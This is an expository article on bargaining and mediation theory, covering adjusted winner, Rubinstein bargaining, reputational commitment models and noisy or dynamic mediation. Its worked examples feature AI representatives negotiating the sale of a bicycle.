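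Adding up the directions isn't enough. When two people divide $100, one always pulls up and the other down with equal strength. The pulls cancel and the mediator stops wherever it started, even if that is $90 for one side. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiply each pull by the party's distance from its favourite deal:

new draft = old draft + *α* × the sum over parties of (distance to favourite deal × preferred direction)

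Here each preferred direction has length 1, and *α* is a step size that shrinks over time. If the draft gives the seller $90, she is $10 from her favourite division and the buyer is $90 from his, so the draft moves towards his. It stops at $50 each whether his utility is *b* or √*b*, so the seller gains nothing from being less afraid than the buyer of losing the deal.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the parties' preferred directions can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In any bargaining problem, a nonlinear transformation can change one party's utilities without changing their order. The preferred directions stay the same, so a fixed procedure must give the same answer. But the transformation can be chosen so that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions change.

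They prove that wherever their own rule comes to rest, no small change would help every party. If each party's losses rise ever more steeply away from a single favourite outcome, the resting point is also efficient, and the rule reaches such a point from any start. The rule is symmetric, and distorting a party's losses doesn't affect it as long as the party still ranks outcomes in the same order. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if it has only one resting point.

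In one simulation, ten agents in two groups chose positions on a plane. Each wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and away from the other. Distorting one group's utilities without changing their order shifted the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky results heavily towards that group, while the new rule still gave a balanced result. In a second simulation, the mediator divided a fund among up to 50 stocks for ten simulated investors, using only comparisons. Its result got closer to the exact answer as it asked more questions, up to 10,000 per investor at every step. An AI representative might answer that many, but its principal won't. Neither simulation tested how people or AI representatives would behave if they could gain by answering strategically.

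The rule has two weaknesses for a mediator between stubborn parties. First, it ignores the disagreement point, so it can propose $50 to a seller who could get $60 elsewhere. Second, on a single issue it amounts to the midpoint rule, applied to the parties' favourite outcomes instead of their claims. If the seller would accept as little as $400 and the buyer would pay up to $500, a seller who names $600 against the buyer's $400 gets a proposal of $500 and the whole surplus. The mediator can prevent this by limiting the talks to prices between $400 and $500, but only if it already knows both sides' limits.

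### Several issues at once

Most negotiations involve more than a price, and the parties can gain by conceding on different issues. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed the adjusted winner procedure for two such parties. Each party privately divides 100 points among the items to show how much it values each one.

Suppose Ruth and Tom are dividing a car, a piano and a savings account. Ruth gives them 60, 25 and 15 points, and Tom gives them 30, 50 and 20. Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. Ruth gets the car, worth 60 to her, and Tom gets the piano and the savings, worth 70 to him.

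Tom is ahead, so the procedure moves something from him to Ruth, beginning with the item on which their valuations are closest in proportion. He values the piano at twice what she does (50 against 25) but the savings at only a third more (20 against 15), so the savings go first. Moving the whole account would put Ruth ahead, so they share it. If she gets a fraction *p*, the totals are equal when

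60 + 15*p* = 70 − 20*p*

This gives *p* = 2/7. Ruth gets the car and two sevenths of the savings, and Tom gets the piano and the other five sevenths. Each gets about 64.3 points, compared with 50 if they had split every item in half.

If both parties report honestly, adjusted winner guarantees that their totals are equal, that neither would rather have the other's share, and that the division is efficient. It never splits more than one item. These guarantees hold only if an item's value doesn't depend on who gets the others. They don't extend to three or more parties, for whom such a division may not exist.

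The limit of 100 points stops either side from claiming that everything matters enormously. It also assumes that the whole collection is equally important to both, as does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The two methods give the same result when failing to agree is worth zero points to both parties. The Nash solution would leave Ruth with 60 points and Tom with 70, because he would lose proportionally more than she would gain if any of the savings moved to her.

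How long a party holds out has no effect on the procedure. But a party that knows the other's points can do better by lying about its own. Suppose Ruth finds out Tom's points. She needs only a little over 30 to win the car, so she reports 32 for the car, 47 for the piano and 21 for the savings. She wins the car and the savings and appears to be slightly ahead, so she gives Tom 3/41 of the savings. By their real values, Ruth ends up with 73.9 points and Tom with 51.5.

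Tom could do the same to her. If he knows her numbers and she reports them honestly, he can report 57, 26 and 17 and end up with about 74 points to her 51. An AI representative that has dealt with the other side before, or has seen how similar principals answer, may be able to guess the other side's numbers well enough to try this.

If both try it at once, the procedure gives Tom the car and Ruth the piano, the opposite of what they want. Ruth also wins the savings and gives 11/38 of them to Tom. By their real values, each ends up with about 36 points, far less than the 64.3 each would have had by telling the truth.

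## Why two rule-following bargainers can still divide unequally

Ruth and Tom agreed to let adjusted winner decide, but the seller and the buyer of the bicycle have made no such agreement. The price could end up almost anywhere between $400 and $500, even if their representatives never lie, know that the surplus is $100, follow every rule of the negotiation and do their best for their principals.

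### Simultaneous demands

The simplest illustration is the Nash demand game. Each representative writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands total $100 or less, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

If the buyer's representative expects the seller's to demand $90, its best demand is $10, since $11 would lose the deal and $9 would give away a dollar. If the seller's representative expects the buyer's to demand $10, its best demand is $90. Neither can do better by changing only its own demand, so game theorists call this pair of demands an equilibrium. Every other pair that adds up to $100 is an equilibrium too. So is the pair in which both demand the whole $100 and get nothing, because neither side can gain anything by changing only its own demand.

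Being rational lets a representative choose the best response to what it expects, but doesn't determine what it should expect. A mediator could help by suggesting a price, which would give both sides the same expectation. Unfortunately, a suggestion of $490 would align their expectations as well as one of $450.

Repeated dealings don't narrow the possible splits either. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) studies two sides that interact repeatedly and can offer each other enforceable contracts. Abreu and Pearce note that theory alone doesn't predict the split, because so many outcomes are equilibria.

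### Taking turns

Real negotiators can turn down an offer and make another. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two sides take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts. A gain is worth less to each side the longer it waits, and a side's discount factor is the fraction of the value that remains after one more round. If the seller's discount factor is 0.95 and the buyer's is 0.90, $100 in the next round is worth $95 now to the seller and $90 to the buyer.

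Let *v*₁ be the fraction that the seller gets when she proposes, and *v*₂ the fraction that the buyer gets when he does. The seller should offer the buyer exactly what rejecting her offer and proposing next would be worth to him today. He would reject less, and there is no reason to give him more. The buyer reasons in the same way, so with discount factors *d*₁ for the seller and *d*₂ for the buyer,

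1 − *v*₁ = *d*₂*v*₂ and 1 − *v*₂ = *d*₁*v*₁

Solving the two equations gives

*v*₁ = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂) = 0.10/0.145 ≈ 0.69

The seller asks for $69 and the buyer accepts immediately. He could get $34.48 by waiting for his turn, but the delay would reduce its value to $31.03, which is what she is already offering. This is the only equilibrium if neither side believes threats that the other wouldn't want to carry out. The buyer may announce that he will reject anything below $50, but he has no reason to reject $31 once she offers it.

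Most of the seller's advantage comes from patience. If the buyer proposed first, the seller would still get $65.52. Going first also helps. If both discount factors were 0.90, the first proposer would get $52.63. That advantage shrinks as the rounds get shorter, and if both factors were 0.99, the first proposer would get $50.25.

Other details of the procedure matter even when the rounds are very short. Abreu and Gul point out that Rubinstein's split then depends on how long each side must wait between rejecting an offer and getting an answer to its counter-offer. Suppose the principals are equally impatient, but the seller's representative needs one second to get a counter-offer across and the buyer's needs three. The seller gets about $75 because each rejection delays the buyer three times as long as it delays her, even though a few seconds' delay barely reduces the value of a deal to either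 side. In their survey *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) describe this dependence on unobserved details as a common criticism of Rubinstein's approach.

A mediator could choose the first proposer at random and make both sides wait equally long. With the original discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the seller would still get about $67 on average, because she is more patient.

### Different standards of fairness

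Two representatives may each want a fair division but disagree about what that is. In the example of the cautious buyer with utility √*b*, the Nash solution gave the seller $66.67, while an equal-money split gave her $50. If her representative follows the Nash solution and the buyer's insists on equal money, their demands total $116.67. That is more than the $100 available, so there is no deal, even though both are following respectable rules.

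*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Choosing B together gives the largest total, while choosing S together is best for the worse-off player. If they let a coin flip they can both see decide between these two outcomes, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. But if one player wants the largest total and the other wants the best result for the worse-off player, the first chooses B, the second chooses S, and both get nothing.

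This kind of disagreement requires some asymmetry between the players. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for one choice and 2 and 3 for the other, the coin would be the right choice under every impartial standard. Some selfish demands also cannot be passed off as principled. When the choice is between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, the second pair is worse under any impartial standard because it has a lower total, is less equal and leaves the worst-off player with less. Still, the standards already compared for the cautious buyer differ enough to allow plenty of sincere disagreement.

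Stastny and colleagues tested the idea with simple learning programs, not language models. They trained agents in pairs, then matched agents from different pairs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these strangers usually cooperated. In two bargaining games, one a repeated version of the B-or-S game, agents did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same standard than with their training partners, and much worse with strangers that followed a different one. One training method didn't specify a standard, but separate runs of it still settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs clashed.

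The other bargaining game showed how a disagreement about fairness can look like cheating. Two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Both agents had to step on some coins together, which helped one agent more than the other. Other coins were for one agent alone. If the agent falling behind occasionally took one of these, the result was more equal. But agents trained to maximize the total sometimes treated taking a solo coin as a breach of cooperation and punished it.

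As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. If an agent noticed that its opponent was merely following a different standard, it would pick again from its own list instead of punishing the opponent. The two then failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common.

The remedy favours the agent that accepts fewer standards. An agent that accepts two standards ends up following whichever one its opponent insists on. In the bicycle sale, the seller gets $50 if her representative accepts either the Nash solution or equal money and the buyer's representative accepts only equal money. She gets $66.67 if the buyer's representative accepts either standard and hers accepts only the Nash solution. Insisting on one principle therefore works much like committing to a number, even if the representative believes in the principle.

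The experiments also made agreement easier than it usually is. Each agent knew the other's payoffs exactly, and the designers supplied the list of standards. Real representatives may have to guess what each term is worth to the other side while also working out whether that side has a different idea of fairness.

### A small chance of stubbornness

In Rubinstein's game, each side knows that the other will eventually take a good enough offer. Roger Myerson removed this certainty for one side in a 1991 textbook. In the bicycle example, with both principals again valuing every dollar equally, this would mean that everyone knows the buyer's representative is flexible, but there is a small chance that the seller's is committed to $70. If the two can make offers quickly enough, this chance gets the seller close to $70, whichever side is more patient.

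Fanning and Wolitzky explain why. The buyer's representative will turn down $30 only if it thinks the seller's representative is likely to soften soon. Each time the seller's representative doesn't soften, the buyer's becomes more convinced that the seller's is committed, so the buyer's must give in by some date. Shortly before that date, a seller's representative that is flexible would rather hold out for $70 than soften. The buyer's representative can foresee this, so it gains nothing by waiting until then and gives in earlier. The same argument applies to the earlier date, and when offers are frequent the delay shrinks almost to nothing.

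Abreu and Gul extend this to the case where either side may be committed. Say both representatives have asked for $70. At any moment, either can give in and take $30, so a flexible one has to decide how long to hold out.

If a flexible representative makes the obvious offer of $50, it reveals that it is flexible, because a committed one would never make that offer. If the other side might still be committed, Myerson's argument applies, and the representative that offered $50 ends up with about $30. So when offers are frequent, proposing a compromise is no better than giving in. Fanning's mediator is meant to ease this difficulty.

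The rules for taking turns also matter much less here than in Rubinstein's game. Abreu and Gul prove that, once both sides have made their opening demands, the outcome no longer depends on who can make an offer when, as long as both can make offers often. The seller therefore no longer benefits from having a faster representative, and the side with the stronger reputation for stubbornness has an advantage instead.

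### The contest between two reputations

The seller demands a share *a*₁ and the buyer a share *a*₂, and the two demands add up to more than 1. Their discount rates, *r*₁ and *r*₂, measure how quickly a gain loses value to each of them as they wait.

If the seller's representative waits a little longer, it puts off the 1 − *a*₂ it could have now, at a cost of *r*₁(1 − *a*₂) per day. If the buyer's representative gives in meanwhile, the seller gets *a*₁ instead of 1 − *a*₂, an improvement of *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. The buyer's representative must give in at a rate *λ*₂ that exactly balances the two:

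*λ*₂(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1) = *r*₁(1 − *a*₂)

*λ*₂ = *r*₁(1 − *a*₂)/(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)

If the other side's representative gave in faster, the seller's representative would want to wait. If it gave in more slowly, the seller's representative would give up immediately. The rate at which the seller's representative gives in follows the same formula, with the numbers 1 and 2 swapped.

Suppose a deal loses value for both sides at a rate of 10% a day. Each side can take $30 now, so waiting a day costs it about $3. It would gain an extra $40 if the other side gave in. Each side therefore gives in at a rate of 3/40, or 7.5% a day. This rate is an average over committed and flexible representatives, since neither side knows which kind it faces.

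Only flexible representatives ever give in, so each day without a concession makes a side look more committed. If a side had probability *z* of being committed at the start and gives in at rate *λ*, its reputation after *t* days is *z* × e^(*λt*). It reaches certainty after

*T* = −ln(*z*)/*λ*

Now suppose the seller's representative has a 20% chance of being committed, the buyer's has a 5% chance, and each side knows both figures. If neither gave in at the start, the seller's reputation would reach 100% after about 21 days and the buyer's after about 40 days.

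That can't be an equilibrium. On day 21 the buyer's representative, if flexible, would be certain it faced a committed opponent and would give in immediately. A flexible seller's representative that foresaw this would stop giving in just before then, but the balance requires it to keep giving in at a constant rate. Both reputations must therefore reach 100% on the same day.

To catch up, the buyer's side must sometimes concede at the very start. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible buyer's representatives are committed and 95 are flexible. If 75 of the flexible ones give in immediately, the 5 committed ones make up 20% of the 25 still holding out. The buyer's reputation then equals the seller's, and the two rise together. The buyer's side therefore gives in at once with a probability of 75%, or about 79% if its representative is flexible. The seller's representative won't also give in at the start,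 because it would rather wait a moment to see whether the buyer's does.

A flexible seller's representative gets $70 if the buyer's gives in at once. If not, it expects the equivalent of $30, because it is then indifferent between waiting and giving in. Its expected payoff is

0.75 × $70 + 0.25 × $30 = $60

A flexible buyer's representative expects $30, which is what it gets by giving in immediately.

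When the buyer's side doesn't give in, the standoff can last up to three weeks. After that, the only negotiations still open are the 1% in which both representatives are committed, and these never reach agreement. On average, delay and breakdown together cost the two sides about $10 of the $100.

### Being thought stubborn

The flexible seller in this example has the same patience, the same outside options and the same willingness to compromise as the flexible buyer. She gets twice as much because the buyer thinks her representative is more likely to be committed. With the same demands and discount rates, other beliefs give other results:

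| Seller's chance of being committed | Buyer's chance of being committed | Who may give in at once | Flexible seller expects | Flexible buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | Buyer (75%) | $60 | $30 |
| 10% | 5% | Buyer (50%) | $50 | $30 |
| 5% | 5% | Neither | $30 | $30 |
| 20% | 20% | Neither | $30 | $30 |
| 5% | 20% | Seller (75%) | $30 | $60 |

If the buyer's reputation for stubbornness rises from 5% to 20%, the seller loses her $30 advantage, but the standoff uses up that money and the buyer gains nothing. He gains only if his reputation exceeds hers. So when both sides try to look tougher, they may only destroy the surplus. A mediator who remarks to the buyer that the seller's side seems very firm could also shift money to her, even if the remark is mistaken.

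Being committed is worth slightly less to a negotiator than being thought committed. In the worked case, a committed seller's representative expects about $59.80, compared with $60 for a flexible one, because the committed representative can't give up when it meets a committed opponent.

A flexible representative can benefit from seeming committed without lying, since it only has to repeat its demand. But if the buyer's representative asks, "Would you ever take less than $70?", a committed representative can truthfully say no, while a flexible one that never lies would have to admit its flexibility or refuse to answer, and the refusal might give it away. Strict honesty could therefore stop flexible representatives from passing as committed, provided they can predict their own behaviour and the other side trusts their answers. Committed representatives would still get their $70 from flexible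 opponents, though, and principals would have more reason to send them.

Reputation can affect the price even without a visible standoff. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a version by Shinsuke Kambe in which each side first chooses a demand and then, with a known probability, becomes unable to abandon it. The two sides choose demands that add up to exactly $100 and would make the contest a tie. If the probability is 20% for the seller and 5% for the buyer, and both are equally patient, the seller asks for about $65 and the buyer for about $35, and they agree immediately.

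A modest demand can make up for a weaker reputation. A side that asks for less offers its opponent more, so the opponent loses more by waiting, and each day of holding out builds the modest side's reputation faster. In Abreu and Gul's model, equally patient sides therefore end up near $50 each when commitment becomes very rare and many different demands are possible. The contest then lasts so long that the faster growth outweighs any fixed difference in starting reputations.

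"Very rare" may mean rarer than one would expect. If the seller still demands $70 and is still four times as likely as the buyer to be committed, but the buyer asks for only $60, he wins the contest only if his chance of being committed is below 1 in 256. At 1% for him and 4% for her, the seller still has the advantage. AI representatives that refuse to budge may well be more common than that.

Good outside options can remove the benefit of looking committed, according to a result by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that Fanning and Wolitzky report. If each side could get $35 elsewhere, a representative convinced that its opponent was committed to $70 would leave rather than take the remaining $30. Looking committed would then only drive the other side away, so two flexible representatives would settle at once for about $50 each. But a representative committed to $60 leaves the other side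 $40, which is more than the outside option, so a flexible representative could still gain by imitating it.

### When stubborn bargainers choose their demands

In Abreu and Gul's model, committed types have preset demands. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets stubborn bargainers choose their opening demand, though they still can't concede afterwards. With this change, the model no longer clearly predicts the split.

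Suppose everyone expects the seller's representative to ask for $80 of the $100 and the buyer's to ask for $20, whether or not they are stubborn. If the buyer's representative asks for $50 instead, the seller's representative concludes from this that the buyer's is flexible and waits for it to give in. A flexible representative then gives in and gets the same $20 as before, while a stubborn one loses the deal, so neither type has a reason to ask for more. The same reasoning supports any other division of the $100, whether stubbornness is rare or common.

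Most of Sanktjohanser's analysis concerns equilibria in which the two sides follow the same strategy. They then expect equal payoffs, but the amount they lose to delay varies. In one example, a tenth of bargainers are stubborn, and both stubborn and flexible bargainers sometimes ask for a third of the surplus and sometimes for four fifths. A flexible side expects about $37, so over a quarter of the surplus is lost. When stubbornness is very rare, each side can expect anything from almost nothing to almost $50, depending on the pair of demands.

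Stubborn bargainers may ask for less than flexible ones. If half of all bargainers are stubborn, there is an equilibrium in which the stubborn ask for a third and the flexible ask for four fifths. Incompatible demands are riskier for stubborn bargainers because they can't back down. In this equilibrium, a long standoff happens only when both sides are flexible, so a mediator can't safely treat either a high demand or a long delay as a sign of stubbornness.

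Once both sides have made their demands, the contest proceeds exactly as in Abreu and Gul's model. If both have asked for $70 and the chances that they are committed are 20% and 5%, their payoffs when flexible are still $60 and $30, respectively. But theory no longer determines which demands the two sides will make or what each will conclude from the other's.

Sanktjohanser also identifies two conditions that restore the even split, at least when equally patient sides follow the same strategy and flexible and stubborn bargainers make the same demands. The first is that some bargainers have a built-in commitment to exactly half and all kinds of stubbornness are extremely rare. The second is that an unexpected demand always leaves some suspicion that it came from a stubborn bargainer. The second condition seems reasonable, since it would be odd to be certain that an unexpected demand for half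 was a bluff. However, in an earlier version of *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) reports that the wide range of payoffs passes D1, a standard test for implausible beliefs.

Stubbornness still gives a side some advantage even without assuming that both sides expect the same equilibrium. Fanning and Wolitzky summarise a model in which a side announces a plan of demands and then becomes committed to it with probability *z*. If the other side is flexible and acts rationally on some belief about its opponent, the first side can guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln *z*). When dividing $100, that is about $38 if the probability is 20% and $25 if it is 5%. The first side secures this share by demanding it at the start and raising the demand over time to make up for the delay.

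Which model fits depends on where the stubbornness comes from. In the 2022 version, Sanktjohanser compares Abreu and Gul's committed type to an employee whose manager sends them with a demand and no room to negotiate. Her own model is meant for cases like a political leader who knows that backing down would hurt them at home and chooses a demand with that in mind. An AI representative with a fixed minimum price resembles the employee. But if its principal, or the company that developed it, chose that minimum to get a better deal, the case is more like the leader's.

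## What a mediator without power to impose can do

A flexible representative can't safely propose a compromise to an opponent that might be committed. John Dunlop, a mediator and former US Secretary of Labor, described the same problem from experience in 1984. He said that near the end of a hard negotiation, each side wants the other to move first, and any move may look like willingness to accept the other side's full position.

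Dunlop's remedy was for each side to tell the mediator privately whether it would accept a particular package. If both would, the mediator brings them together and announces that, "even if they do not know it, they have an agreement." If only one would, the mediator says nothing, so the side that refused never learns that the other was willing. Fanning tested this procedure mathematically by adding a mediator to Abreu and Gul's model of flexible and committed bargainers.

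Suppose both representatives in the bicycle sale have demanded $75 of the $100, each has a 25% chance of being committed, and the principals are equally patient and value every dollar equally. Without a mediator, a flexible side expects only $25, the same as it would get by giving in immediately. Suppose a mediator then privately proposes $50 each. A committed representative will never accept, but a flexible one might.

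### Why silence gives too much away

The procedure can't rely on every flexible representative accepting. If all of them were expected to accept, a seller's representative that had accepted and heard nothing would know that the buyer's representative had refused and so must be committed. It would then take the remaining $25 at once. A flexible buyer's representative can foresee this, and will refuse the $50 to get $75 a moment later.

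Accepting only some of the time doesn't help. After a silence, a representative that accepted is always more suspicious of its opponent than one that refused. Fanning proves that on at least one side the representatives that accepted must then give in immediately, which again makes refusing the better choice for the other side. Outcomes are exactly the same as without a mediator, even if the parties can submit their acceptances at any time.

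In the version of the paper published in 2021, Fanning concludes that the procedure can benefit flexible bargainers, but only if the mediator sometimes fails to suggest a deal that both sides have accepted. The mediator's silence then doesn't prove that either side refused.

In the example, the mediator can announce up to 79% of the deals that both sides accept. Of every 100 opponents a flexible representative might face, 25 are committed and 75 are flexible. The mediator announces a deal with about 60 of the flexible ones and withholds it with the other 15. After a silence, the chance that the opponent is committed is therefore 25 in 40, or about 62%, and the representative has reason to hold out for a while. A flexible side now expects

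0.60 × $50 + 0.40 × $25 = $40

A representative that secretly refuses can still get $75 from a flexible opponent, but it has to wait. When the mediator announces 79% of deals, the expected wait reduces the $75 to the equivalent of $50, so refusing gains nothing. If the mediator announced a larger share, its silence would be stronger evidence of commitment, opponents would give in sooner, and refusing would become profitable.

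The noise could come from an unreliable channel with an 11% chance of losing each acceptance, and the effect would be the same. When commitment is rare, the mediator doesn't need to know the odds or choose the terms. It can send both sides an arbitrary signal and let them work out the division, now that each knows the other is flexible.

A mediator would find it hard to keep to this procedure. Once both parties have accepted, announcing the deal would make them both better off, and if they expect the mediator to do so every time, silence again means that one of them refused. A human mediator can't easily prove that she would have kept quiet, but a program could, because attestation would let the parties confirm that it withholds a fifth of the deals. The program would also have to be limited to one run. If the parties could try five times, with a fresh random draw each time, two willing sides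 would fail to get their deal less than one time in 2,000, so silence in all five would again mean refusal.

### Making some deals wait

Dunlop's mediator can act at only one moment. Fanning (2023), in *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*, considers a mediator that can spread its suggestions over time. The best such mediator asks both sides at the start how flexible they are. It then suggests a deal early if both sides are flexible and delays it if either is committed.

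The 2019 draft of the earlier paper works out the details for two sides with the same patience, demands and chance of commitment. If both tell the mediator they are flexible, it proposes half each, sometimes immediately and sometimes later. If only one says so, the mediator eventually advises that side to accept the other's demand. If neither says so, the mediator never says anything.

Suppose again that both sides demand $75, but now half of all representatives are committed and a deal loses value at 10% a day. By Fanning's formulas, about 54% of flexible pairs settle immediately. The mediator suggests no deals between a flexible and a committed side for almost three days. It then suggests two thirds of these deals at once and the rest gradually, finishing after eight and a half days. Without a mediator, the standoff could last two weeks. A flexible side expects $32, compared with $25 without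 a mediator and $30 with the noisy version of Dunlop's procedure.

The initial delay discourages lying, provided commitment is not too likely. A flexible representative that tells the truth makes a deal at a committed side's price only if its opponent is committed, and it gains $25. One that pretends to be committed makes such a deal only if its opponent is flexible, and it gains $75. If *z* is the probability that the opponent is committed, the delayed deals are worth *z* × $25 on average to the truthful representative and (1 − *z*) × $75 to the pretender. With *z* at 50%, that is $12.50 against $37.50, so the delay hurts the pretender more. With *z* at 80%, it is $20 against $15, so the delay hurts the truthful representative more.

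The two amounts are equal when *z* is 75%, the same as the share demanded. This gives Fanning's condition for symmetric sides that value every dollar equally: a mediator can improve on direct bargaining if and only if the probability of commitment is smaller than the share that committed sides demand. Two equal demands conflict only if each is above half, so a mediator can always help when fewer than half of representatives are committed. *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* states a similar limit in terms of each side's share of the payoff in the agreement it likes best.

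Oddly, a mediator may be able to help only if the parties are far apart. If 70% of representatives are committed, a mediator can help when both sides demand $75 but not when both demand $60. Larger demands still leave flexible sides with less overall.

If the principals are risk-averse, a mediator can help no matter how common commitment is. In a standoff between two flexible sides, each ends up with either $25 or $75. The cautious buyer, whose utility is the square root of his share, gets an average utility of 6.83 from an even chance of $25 or $75, but 7.07 from a certain $50. Replacing the gamble with its average helps both sides even if no deal comes any sooner. The same is true when there are several things to divide. If Ruth and Tom each had an even chance of taking everything, they would expect 50 points each. Giving Ruth the car and Tom the piano can get both of them more than 60.

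Fanning's optimum applies to bargaining in "good faith", a term from US labour law that here means a flexible side never demands more than a committed one would. Without this restriction, if the sides are risk-averse and commitment is rare, the mediator can do better by telling one flexible side, chosen at random, to claim the whole $100. The other side then gets nothing if it gives in without the mediator, so it has less reason to mislead the mediator.

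### When one side looks tougher

A mediator can also help when the two sides differ slightly. In one of Fanning's examples, each side has a 25% chance of being committed to its demand, which is $75 for the first and $70 for the second. If they bargain directly, the first expects $30 when flexible and the second expects $34. If a mediator proposes an even split and announces only 66% of the deals both accept, each expects $40 when flexible.

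A mediator can help less when the difference in reputation is larger. In the standoff where both demanded $70 and the chances of commitment were 20% for the seller and 5% for the buyer, a flexible seller expected $60 and a flexible buyer $30. A compromise has to give each side at least what it could get from a flexible opponent by pretending to be committed. By Fanning's formulas, that is about $63 for the seller and $37 for the buyer, which uses up the whole $100. The noisy procedure can therefore announce at most about one in 18 of the deals that both would accept, and it makes the two sides better off by less than 50 cents in total.

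If commitment is rarer, at 4% and 1%, the mediator can announce 80% of these deals, but only at a price that gives the seller about $62 to $64. At $63, a flexible seller expects about $62 and a flexible buyer $35, compared with $60 and $30 in direct bargaining. The mediator recovers most of the money they would have wasted, but the seller still gets far more than the buyer. If the mediator proposed $50 each, the seller's representative would refuse.

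In the online appendix to the published paper, Fanning proves that mediation can benefit both sides even if they differ in patience and each might be committed to any of several demands, provided commitment is rare enough. The proof uses a mediator that gives the weaker side just enough to get it to reveal its flexibility, and gives the stronger side the rest. If the stronger side has demanded $70, the weaker one gets little more than $30. Other divisions may work too. The proof shows that a mediator can make both sides better off without making the division fairer.

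That mediator also adjusts its help so that neither side changes its opening demand. Fanning's 2019 draft reports that if mediation instead works better after large demands, flexible sides may make such demands more often, and both sides can end up worse off than with no mediator.

### Sides that really are committed

Under Fanning's best mediator, a side gains no advantage by pretending to be stubborn. But a side that really is committed to its demand still eventually gets all of it from a flexible opponent. If both sides are committed, they reach no deal.

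When both sides demand $75 and half of all representatives are committed, a committed side that meets a flexible one gets $75 after a delay, which makes it worth about $53 at the start. The flexible side gets the equivalent of about $18. The ratio is three to one, the same as without a mediator. The committed side gains from mediation, because the longer standoff without it would reduce the value of its $75 to about $44. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, a principal with a committed representative expects about $26 with the mediator and $22 without.

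A mediator could try to find out which side is really committed. An AI mediator could perhaps do this by reading a representative's instructions or testing a copy of the representative. Fanning describes a model by the economist Basak in which an informed mediator can reveal evidence about whether a side is committed. If the evidence is conclusive, revealing it removes the delay whenever at least one side is flexible. But this is because a flexible side gives in immediately once it knows its opponent is committed, so the committed side gets its $75 sooner. If the evidence is only moderately reliable, revealing it can leave the parties worse off than if the mediator had said nothing.

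### If the third party could impose terms

Fanning compares the mediator with a third party that can impose either agreement or permanent disagreement, to see how much the lack of power matters. This third party asks each side whether it is committed and never makes a side that says yes accept less than its demand. The table shows what a flexible side expects to get when both sides demand $75.

| Chance that each side is committed | No third party | Dunlop's procedure with noise | Best mediator | Imposed terms |
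|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $25 | $40 | $41 | $42 |
| 50% | $25 | $30 | $32 | $38 |
| 80% | $25 | $25 | $25 | $30 |

With imposed terms, two flexible sides always get $50 each immediately. When at least half of the representatives are committed, deals between a flexible and a committed side can also go through immediately, so no money is lost to delay. When 80% are committed, a mediator that cannot impose terms achieves nothing, but imposed terms give a flexible side as much as it could get if everyone knew who was committed.

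An arbitrator has this advantage because it can hold a side to its first answer. Under mediation, a flexible representative can claim to be committed, wait to see whether the other side gives in, and take the $25 if it doesn't. Lying is riskier under arbitration because the representative can't concede later. Fanning notes that a mediator does as well as an arbitrator in a one-shot model of conflict by Hörner and colleagues, where nobody can hold out and concede later.

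When commitment is less common, the third party has to delay or refuse some deals between a flexible and a committed side, to stop flexible sides from pretending to be committed. When 25% of sides are committed, it can delay all these deals until they have lost a quarter of their value, or permanently refuse a deal to one in four of these pairs. Either rule would be difficult to enforce, because both parties would prefer an immediate deal at the committed side's price, and courts don't usually enforce a contract when breaking it harms nobody.

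Fanning assumes that even this third party must give a committed side its full demand in every deal. The third party therefore saves money that a mediator would lose, but it doesn't divide the surplus more equally between a flexible side and a committed one. An arbitrator that ignored the demand would have to overrule a party that had said it would rather have no deal than accept less.

### Hidden price limits

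Dunlop's procedure works better when a party's secret is how much it values the deal. In *Mediation*, Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics study two sides that each have a private reservation value, the least they would accept. Each side sends the mediator a sealed offer, which it can improve at any time but can't take back. The mediator adds no noise. It announces a deal as soon as the offers are compatible and otherwise says nothing.

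Suppose the mediator allows three prices for the bicycle: $410, $450 and $490. The seller starts at $490 and the buyer at $410. If she won't sell below $430 and he won't pay more than $470, neither can accept the other's opening price, so they will never agree if both hold to their opening prices. With the mediator, both can move secretly to $450.

The procedure works here without noise because of these extra deals. In the model with committed types, two flexible sides would eventually have agreed anyway, and a committed side won't accept a compromise, so offering one creates no new deals. With private limits, the compromise lets people who otherwise couldn't trade do so. Fanning explains that what they gain can make up for the temptation to hold out.

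Jarque and colleagues show that there is always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the mediator's compromise. In the symmetric case, an equilibrium that uses the compromise exists only if few enough bargainers could accept the other side's extreme price. If many could, a bargainer does better by waiting for the other side to give in.

Offering more prices isn't necessarily better. In one calculation, each side's minimum was equally likely to be anywhere from about 19% to 75% of the total, and the two extreme deals gave one side 25% and the other 75%. Adding one compromise halfway between them raised the measure of total welfare from 0.034 to 0.095, but three compromises raised it only to 0.063, and seven left it at 0.034. More prices allow more pairs to trade, but each added price slows down the concessions. A mediator that lets AI representatives haggle over every cent may therefore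 serve them worse than one that offers a few round figures, though the best number of prices depends on how the minimums are distributed.

The ban on taking back offers also matters because, without it, a side could briefly offer the compromise to see whether the other side was offering it, then withdraw. AI representatives could do this many times a second.

The mediator may not improve on the best the parties could do alone. Fanning points out that direct bargaining with private limits has many equilibria, and Jarque and colleagues compare their mediated equilibrium with the standoff between extreme prices. Ponsatí had found that some equilibria of face-to-face bargaining use compromises and are more efficient than that standoff.

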